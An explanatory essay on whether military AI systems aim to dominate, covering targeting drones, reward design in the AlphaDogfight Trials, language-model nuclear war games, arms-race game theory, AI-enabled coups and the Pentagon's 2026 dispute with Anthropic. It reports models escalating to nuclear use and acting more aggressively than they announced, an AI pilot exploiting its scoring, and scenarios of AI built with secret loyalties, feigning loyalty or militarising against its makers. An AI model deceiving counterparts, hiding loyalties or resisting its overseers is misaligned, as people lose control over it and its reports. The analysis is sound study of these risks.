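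An army does not need a special system for this work. Basu (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic found an Iran-linked operation had used Claude to help target American naval forces. Anthropic also tested a range of models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, and newer models did steadily better. Models that anyone can download did worse than the best ones but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

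A system that proposes targets produces a score or a mark on a map. It isn't an autonomous soldier, because it has no weapon and somebody else has to order the attack. If the officers' account is right, Lavender's aim was to find people who resembled known militants, and it gained nothing from anyone's death. But an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds contributes little to the decision, so the machine can in practice determine who dies even when a person formally has to approve. That is a serious objection to how an army uses such a system, but it doesn't mean the system wants to kill, let alone rule.

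### American plans

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. The document isn't secret, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg, which read it, reports that it describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

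The same chapter says American forces may even need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI. It also warns that AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area.

This is a forecast in an official document, not an order to build or use anything. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On the day of the report, the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information. At least for now, that network belongs with the systems that advise people.

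On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth American combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon is to confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027.

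In early December 2026, the command had an approved mission and a planning team, but no permanent commander. Fully creating it requires a law, although according to the memorandum, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command's mission is largely to buy and use cheap drones in large numbers, although its name suggests an army of machines that decide for themselves. The memorandum refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to winning the "cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap equipment. The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. Remotely piloted drones would serve the mission as well as autonomous ones, and nothing in the stated mission gives machines aims of their own.

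### Ukrainian and Chinese programmes

Ukraine's position is somewhat contradictory. Its rules require a person to confirm the target, and Polozhukho says his unit always keeps an operator in control. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that soldiers also say people still make the decision to attack. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister until July 2026, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. Kokhanovskyy says the government is also discussing looser rules with companies.

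In March 2026, Fedorov announced that Ukraine would let its partners train AI on millions of labelled frames of combat footage, as Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reports. A program can learn from such frames what a truck or a trench looks like from above. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 drones that would intercept other drones and need a person only at the last step, according to a Small Wars Journal article. Because it would target drones in the air, it would avoid much of the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians. Beskrestnov thinks that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets before Russia did, but that Russia was quicker to mass-produce the technology.

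China has released less information that outsiders can check. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in May 2024 state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. The footage is not evidence of an autonomous soldier, because a robot can carry a rifle while a person chooses its targets.

### Humanoid soldiers

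After his dismissal, Fedorov announced a private initiative, the "Army of Robots", at a conference in Lviv on 26 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, he wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within twelve. Humanoids could eventually replace soldiers in trenches.

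These are targets, and the fighting robots in the accompanying video were AI-generated. Even in the video, the narrator says that people control the machines from a safe distance and enter a position once it has been cleared. That would make the humanoid a remote-controlled or supervised weapon. Ukraine already uses many ground robots on wheels or tracks, mostly to carry supplies. Some have taken part in assaults without infantry, but human soldiers still have to go in afterwards to occupy the ground.

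Past announcements are a reason to be cautious about new ones. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large combat drone that was supposed to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Three years later, it was still in development. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Meanwhile, volunteers working in garages had developed the Molniya drone, thousands of which are now in use.

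### What the machines are after

The systems differ a lot in how much people decide in advance. The table shows what remains for the machine to choose.

| System | What people set | What the machine chooses | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Molniya | The object to hit | Its path in the last stretch | In mass use |
| V2U | Reportedly a direction and a class, such as warehouses | Which object to attack | In combat use, on Ukrainian evidence |
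| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | A stretch of the front | Which detected objects to attack | One reported test in about 2024 |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | One gas station and a class, reportedly propane tanks | Which tank to attack | Experimental use in combat |
| DronDoc swarm | An area and classes, including people | Whom or what to attack, and whether to observe or return | No known use |
| Lavender | The marks of a suspected militant | Whom to propose to an officer | Reported use in Gaza; the army disputes the description |

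The aims are very narrow. The widest reportedly used in combat is to destroy whatever the software detects in one stretch of the front until the batteries run out. None refers to power, obedience or anything else that people can or can't do. The villain in the dungeon experiment had to calculate how much power its opponent had left, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drone had only pictures of the terrain and a list of objects. If the drone had reached a tank, it would have destroyed itself in achieving everything it was built for.

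Bondar also describes Russia's machines as independent only at the front line, not across the whole chain. People still decide that gas stations are worth attacking, load the maps, launch the next wave and judge whether the attacks have helped to win the war. A state pursues superiority through those decisions, and the drones take no part in them.

A narrow aim can still be terrible. Replacing "propane tank" with "person" in a drone's list of target classes would make the drone far more dangerous to everyone in its path, but no closer to seeking power over them.

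## What are combat AI systems rewarded for?

The programmers of the Zaporizhzhia drone could list its targets in advance. A dogfight changes too quickly for that, so developers often train AI pilots with rewards. Some teams have published their scoring rules, which show what they wanted the pilot to do, though not exactly what it learned.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfighting competition. Each of the eight finalists entered a program that flew a virtual F-16 fighter against a single opponent at close range. Lockheed Martin's program, PHANG-MAN, came second to one from Heron Systems. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes PHANG-MAN's design in detail.

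An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. It did damage faster when the opponent was closer. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The simulator awarded points only for damage. An untrained AI flying at random rarely gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it might never earn a point or learn anything. Pope and colleagues therefore used advice from fighter pilots to add points for the steps leading up to a good shot, a technique engineers call reward shaping.

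The system had three separate skills, each trained with its own scoring. A positional skill tried to reach the "control zone" behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot take away the pursuer's advantage. Two shooting skills, one conservative and one aggressive, tried for shots from any direction. Another network, the selector, chose ten times a second which skill flew the aircraft. The table gives the main scoring terms, in points at any one moment.

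| What counts | Positional skill | Shooting skills |
|---|---|---|
| Position and aim | From 1 (behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (in front of it) | From 0 (pointing at the opponent) to −1 (pointing away), wherever the opponent is facing |
| Having the opponent in its sights | Up to 3 | Up to 3, or nearly 4 at close range for the aggressive one |
| Being in the opponent's sights | Down to −3 | Down to −3, or nearly −4 at close range for the aggressive one |
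| Flying too low | Down to −4 | Down to −4 |
| Approaching from behind | A gain for closing in, but down to −2 for getting too close | No effect |

These numbers explain much of the aggression. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, 2,000 feet apart, each with the other in its sights. The conservative shooter gains 3 points for its own shot, loses 3 for the opponent's and loses nothing for its aim, so it scores 0. If it turned 90 degrees away, it would give up its own shot, lose about 0.7 points for pointing in the wrong direction, and keep losing 3 until it was out of the line of fire. So it does better to keep going, and if the opponent's aim slips for a moment, it gets the full 3 points. The positional skill earns the same points for shots, but it also loses a point when it is in front of the opponent, whichever way it is pointing, so it does better to get behind.

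On this scoring, an even exchange of fire costs nothing. A pilot who might die in it would presumably disagree.

PHANG-MAN won all five of its fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course for the F-16. It took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. The simulator also gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and remaining health, an advantage no real pilot has. The result is good evidence that the program had mastered the simulator, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in real air combat.

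In early versions, Pope and colleagues penalised the selector whenever it wasn't behind the opponent. They later penalised it instead for not pointing at the opponent, and added a third skill at the same time. Over 300 test fights, wins exceeded losses by 95 before the change, 111 after it, and 134 in the version they entered in the final. The margin was 91 for a later version whose selector was scored only on shots given and received. So they kept the scoring that won fights, which had the unintended effect of producing reckless head-on attacks.

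### The X-62A and its limits

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. It flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the programs being tested were already beating human pilots by May 2024.

In a real aircraft, a head-on pass can kill people on both sides even if nobody fires. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the test teams began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

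More recent tests have involved other parts of a fighter pilot's job. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points in which an AI agent with direct control of the X-62A practised evading missiles. In another series, which the company announced in August 2026, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests had mostly relied on simulated sensor data. Real data is noisier and often incomplete, so using it removes one of PHANG-MAN's unfair advantages. An executive quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) called the result a step towards "AI‑augmented air dominance for the United States". That phrase refers to the country's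 dominance, and the agent's own task was to steer into a good position for an intercept.

The work is also spreading beyond a single experimental aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, while a human remained on the loop.

Test pilots fly aboard the X-62A and can disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026). The Air Force Test Center also reports tests of "enhanced safety rules" that prevent an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set.

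Such a rule overrides the pilot no matter how many points it could gain by breaking the rule, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty in the score. PHANG-MAN's selector, for example, could earn up to 5 points for having the opponent in its sights and lose up to 4 for flying too low. With a clear shot at 1,200 feet, it could therefore come out about a point ahead by staying at that height. In practice it learned to be careful, and the version in the final did not lose any of its 300 test fights by flying too low.

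### One opponent, 300 seconds

PHANG-MAN's reward resembled an aim to dominate in one respect, because the contest was zero-sum and the points for hitting the opponent were nearly a mirror image of the points for being hit. But the score stopped when the fight did, and even the end of the fight counted for little until it was close. Pope and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.99, so each step of delay made a point worth 1 per cent less. For the three skills, which took 50 steps a second, a point two seconds away was worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a point ten seconds away less than 1 per cent. The selector took ten steps a second, so it looked further ahead, but a point a minute away was still worth only about 0.2 per cent.

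To make the aim open-ended, a developer would have to change several things:

- The score would have to continue after the fight. It might add a point for every day on which the enemy could not fly, which would give the machine a reason to prevent the enemy from recovering.
- The machine would need more ways to act. PHANG-MAN could move the throttle and the aircraft's control surfaces. It had no way to attack an airfield or threaten a government, and nothing outside the duel affected its score.
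- "Opponent" would have to mean more than one aircraft at a time. PHANG-MAN trained against about thirty opponents, as well as copies of itself, and the simulator always told it which aircraft to fight. An open-ended version would need some rule for finding new enemies, which brings back the problem of the soldier and the farmer.

Even after all these changes, the machine might aim only to destroy aircraft. It would aim to dominate in the strict sense only if its score also measured the power people have, as the dungeon villain's did.

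Even a machine with a narrow aim could attack the wrong target. PHANG-MAN's data on its opponent included only position, movement, orientation and health. If someone fed it an airliner's position as the opponent's, it would presumably attack the airliner.

Two combat rewards published in 2026 are not open-ended either. *BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator for training AI pilots, lets developers set separate weights for survival, speed, altitude, missile hits, evading missiles and winning, among other things, and any weight can be zero. Whatever the weights, the fight ends within a set time. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), a drone earns points for reaching its destination and loses them for entering an enemy's detection range or breaking its flight limits. It earns nothing for shooting down enemies, so it would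 score best if it never met one.

### Language models in command

A language model in a war game has far more options than an AI pilot. It can negotiate, impose sanctions, invade or launch nuclear weapons, and its instructions can give it a short-term or long-term aim. Researchers have mostly used ordinary models that they hadn't trained to win wars, so any aims the models had in the games came largely from the prompts.

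Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times.

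All five models escalated at first, even when the opening situation contained no conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without such training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

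GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, explained its actions by saying it wanted to destroy a neighbour's nuclear weapons and "establish Red's dominance in the region". The prompt had described Red as a superpower with an ambition to strengthen its influence and increase its territory, so GPT-3.5 was pursuing a goal the researchers had written for it. The prompt did not, however, tell it to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models behave without conflicting goals. They suggest that the models may have picked up a bias towards escalation from academic writing on international relations, which focuses more on how countries escalate conflicts than on how they calm them.

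### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models in charge of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

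Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets, in 95 per cent of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
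| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, although it had already chosen very extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The 95 per cent figure may be a little too high. Payne ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that made the threat without first launching a strike seems to count as having used a weapon. At least three times, a player made such a threat before anyone had fired. King's College London, where Payne works, makes the weaker claim that the models were "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios.

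The models were also good at deceiving one another, which surprised Payne, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. But on the middle rungs of the ladder, where nuclear threats begin, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, usually because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and crossed the tactical threshold every time. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had taught it restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

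A deadline narrows an aim but doesn't necessarily make it milder. If nothing after turn 15 counts, a desperate move on turn 15 brings no later penalty. But the deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

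### What the war games reward

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules for territory and losses did not count civilian deaths. The models saw descriptions of their options but not the numerical values, though they could see after each turn who had gained territory. Under these rules, a model that never conceded may simply have been playing well, much like PHANG-MAN when it attacked head-on.

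The prompts also encouraged escalation. One told the players that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another game, Claude justified a threat against enemy cities by citing its role as the aggressor and the prompt's warning that the opportunity might not come again.

The models were also playing characters. One country's leader was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote in that role that its unpredictable reputation was "a tool, not just a trait", it was at least partly following its instructions. Payne replies that each model kept its own style when it changed sides, and that identical prompts led to very different behaviour. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave if nobody had asked it to win.

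*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in single scenarios, with no opponent to beat and no score. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. We can't compare these figures directly with Payne's, because the models were mostly different and each question stood alone, whereas Payne's crises could build over many turns. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the nuclear use in Payne's games came from the contest itself.

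The answers also varied too much to suggest a settled aim. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, shuffling the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

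One of Payne's games is particularly hard to reconcile with an aim to dominate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis without a deadline, the game lasted the full 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory. A system that aimed for power for its own sake would have had strong reason to press its advantage.

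### Would people have done better?

Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people directly, in a war game with no nuclear options about a crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts, and they shifted when the scenario changed.

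Payne had no human players and compared the models with history instead. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas the models used them in nearly every game. But real leaders would have to live with the consequences, and they have usually had the option of waiting, which loses ground in Payne's game if the other side escalates. Payne also considers that the historical record may be too short, or too lucky, to show how people behave under that much pressure.

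A game's design can also affect how people play. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because abstraction makes it harder to feel how serious a decision is. Researchers would have to give human players the same prompts and scoring, including the ground gained by escalating further than the other side, to find out how much of the aggression came from the models.

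## Who would want machines built for domination, and over whom?

In Payne's war games, the models were prompted to win. Governments set themselves similar goals, some of them publicly. In the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), the Trump administration said it wanted to field "the world's most powerful, lethal, and technologically advanced military". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave "technical overmatch" over adversaries as one reason to use AI, and accused competitors of deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

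In the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than delay. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

The best-known Russian statement dates from September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People less often quote what he added, that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. China's government uses milder words. In 2017 it aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper it set a goal of "world-class" armed forces by the middle of the century and promised never to seek hegemony. Promises like these are easy to make, and Putin's remark about ruling the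 world wasn't a plan.

All of these ambitions concern other states. Treating the race as a game makes it easier to see how they might affect the machines.

### The arms race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide how to introduce military AI. Each can hold back, testing every system thoroughly first, or rush. The table gives invented values for the four possible results, with A's value first.

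| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by holding back. So A rushes whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they each end up with 2 when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual argument for why it is too risky for a state to be careful alone.

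The table leaves out the danger that a rushed system harms its owner, for example by shooting down friendly aircraft or starting a fight nobody ordered. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff of a state that rushes by L points on average. If L is 0.5, rushing is still better in every case. If L is 1.5, a state that rushes alone gets 2.5, and two that rush get 0.5 each. Each state then does best by matching its rival, so A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. Once L is above 2, holding back is better whatever the other side does.

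Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a claim that L is small. He may be right about a drone that recognises propane tanks but wrong about a system that plans campaigns. The states also count only their own losses, so if A's rushed machines mostly kill people in a third country, L stays low for A and the dilemma remains.

Restraint is possible even with the original numbers if the game is repeated. Each state can hold back until the other rushes, then rush in every later round. A state that breaks this arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, whereas one that keeps it gets 3 each time. Keeping it is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one half. For this to work, each side has to see what the other is doing, which is harder with software than with missiles. It also requires that no single round give either side a permanent lead, but a leader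 who believes the winner will rule the world expects the winner to gain such a lead.

Nothing in the table gives either state a reason to want a machine that aims to dominate. Rushing only means testing less, so the race could leave a state with machines whose goals nobody had checked properly. That would be an accident of the kind Russell worried about, and the state that owned the machines would regret it too.

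### Would an advanced AI arm itself?

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger give the machine a larger part in the race. They start from an AI whose goal has no limit in space or time, and which may be a kind one, such as making as many people happy as possible. Such an AI will come into conflict with anyone who wants something else. Its makers could switch it off, states could stop it, and another team could release a rival. It therefore needs the means to defeat all of them, and Turchin and Denkenberger call acquiring those means militarisation. The term covers anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. Their examples of how an AI might hold up rival teams include late-night phone calls to intimidate researchers.

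They expect the AI to have little time for gentler methods. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random moments during one year, the first two would be about eight hours apart on average. They concede that most AI teams aren't trying to build a general intelligence. With only ten teams, the average gap would be about a month.

The argument depends mostly on the AI having an unlimited goal. The coffee robot has no use for an army after it has delivered the coffee. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI without a goal of world domination will probably have a negligible effect on events. That now looks wrong, because nobody has found such a goal in Anthropic's Claude, yet in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel the company to keep supplying it.

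Turchin and Denkenberger's historical evidence is also selective. They point out that Christianity and communism both promised people something good and both produced armed empires. But the Universal Postal Union also had a plan for the entire world, and it spread without military force. Even a ruthless machine would have to weigh what it would lose by fighting. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves cite a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade for as long as trade brings them more than force would.

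The paper's predictions about people have held up better. One is that national defence and advanced AI will merge, and another is that a military project that works with people will have an early advantage over civilian ones. Armed forces have taken up advanced AI, but the Pentagon got Claude from a civilian company whose main product is a general-purpose model. AI has moved towards military use because armies wanted to buy it, which doesn't require any drive in the machine.

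### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler can also use machines against people at home. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders led theirs.

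Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, strike or defect. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines can do these people's jobs, a ruler can replace them with systems loyal only to the ruler. After a coup, the ruler can also replace the allies who helped carry it out.

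The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose it needs twenty commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so once most have obeyed the rest may follow. Twenty robot battalions running copies of one model would probably either all obey or all refuse.

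The head of an AI company could also order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Those systems could do the same to their successors, until some were running military robots that had passed every security test. Or a few officials and executives might keep for themselves an AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning and breaking into computers. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

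For any of this to happen, the machine only has to obey a person who aims to dominate. It doesn't need that aim itself. The Forethought researchers even think that people could stage a coup with machines that only pretended to be loyal. The plotters might then hold power for a while before the machines took it from them.

The argument requires AI far more capable than today's, with systems that beat the best human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, could not have arrested a member of parliament. For loyalties to matter, open or secret, governments and armies must also have given such systems important work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this might fall below $1 with mass production, but they accept that matching people at every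 task would take a lot of further progress.

The check may also have been weaker than the argument suggests, since many dictators have found enough willing men. A robot army would still need electricity, spare parts and ammunition, so for some time a ruler would depend on technicians instead of infantry. Armies will probably test such machines carefully before arming them. The Forethought researchers expect this too, but they think competition with a rival power could cut the testing short. A head of state who mainly wants loyal machines for use at home could also use an arms race to justify hurrying.

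The argument is still fairly convincing as a conditional. If machines ever do everything that soldiers do, whoever decides what the machines obey will have a kind of power that no ruler has had.

### Orders a machine should refuse

Forethought gives the example of an army that buys robots in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey the head of state. The obvious remedy is to put the law first from the start, so that military AI refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers must when an order is plainly criminal.

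Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and those doing AI research to refuse to build in secret loyalties. Rather than rely on the machines' judgement alone, they also want no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies to buy from several suppliers so that one hidden loyalty can't reach every robot. The White House has its own reasons to favour several suppliers, since it complained in its June memorandum about dangerous dependence on single vendors.

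The main objection is that an army depends on obedience, and a machine that delays can get people killed. The Pentagon made this argument in court in 2026. It feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Refusals would also often be wrong, even if the machine were good at judging whether orders are lawful. Suppose a model checks 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and judges each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would stop nearly all of the unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. About ten in every eleven refusals would be mistakes, and commanders would soon demand a way to override them. An enemy could also provoke refusals, for instance by making a military column look like a convoy of refugees.

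This objection is much weaker if the machine refuses only a few unmistakable orders, such as an order to fire on the country's own parliament. Lawful orders seldom look like that. The machine can also refuse by doing nothing and reporting the order, without trying to stop anyone else from carrying it out.

The law itself is a harder problem. A ruler can appoint lawyers who call an order lawful, and in another of Forethought's scenarios the courts give way under pressure and let a president automate the executive branch. A law-following machine is probably most useful against a ruler who hasn't had time to change the law.

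### What a general wants

The best reason to doubt that armed forces would want a machine that aims to dominate is that they need their machines to obey. When a general orders a retreat, the machines have to retreat. A machine whose final goal was power would have a reason to stay, because leaving would mean losing ground, unless it expected to gain more later. It would also have a reason to resist the general's authority, because that authority limits its own power.

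Restricting the goal to the enemy doesn't solve this, because enemies change. After 1945, the United States spent years helping to rebuild West Germany and Japan. A machine with the final goal of keeping Germany weak would have worked against the Marshall Plan. Governments want superiority for the sake of other things and will give some of it up for a good peace, but such a machine would not.

Deterrence is a partial exception. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if nobody can call it off, so a state may gain from a machine it can't control. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. But by most accounts, its designers left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Such a machine would also have the goal of retaliating rather than gaining power.

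The people who might want a machine built for domination are those who don't think like generals. The user who told ChaosGPT to establish global dominance was one, though perhaps the instruction was a joke. Others might be a dictator who is about to lose and wants revenge, or somebody who believes that machines ought to rule. Such people are presumably rare, and most don't have an army's budget, but they will need less money as models become cheaper and more capable.

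### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 lawsuit showed in unusual detail what the American military wanted from AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

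In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance rules with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

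Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might, seemingly in contradiction, use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

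Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

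Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons afterwards in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might "drift" or contain hidden biases and backdoors. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Michael's list shows what the Pentagon feared in a machine, and a hidden wish for power would be a worse fault than anything on it. The government had a reason to stress reliability once it had to defend the designation, but the record contains no sign that anyone on either side wanted Claude to have aims of its own.

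### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
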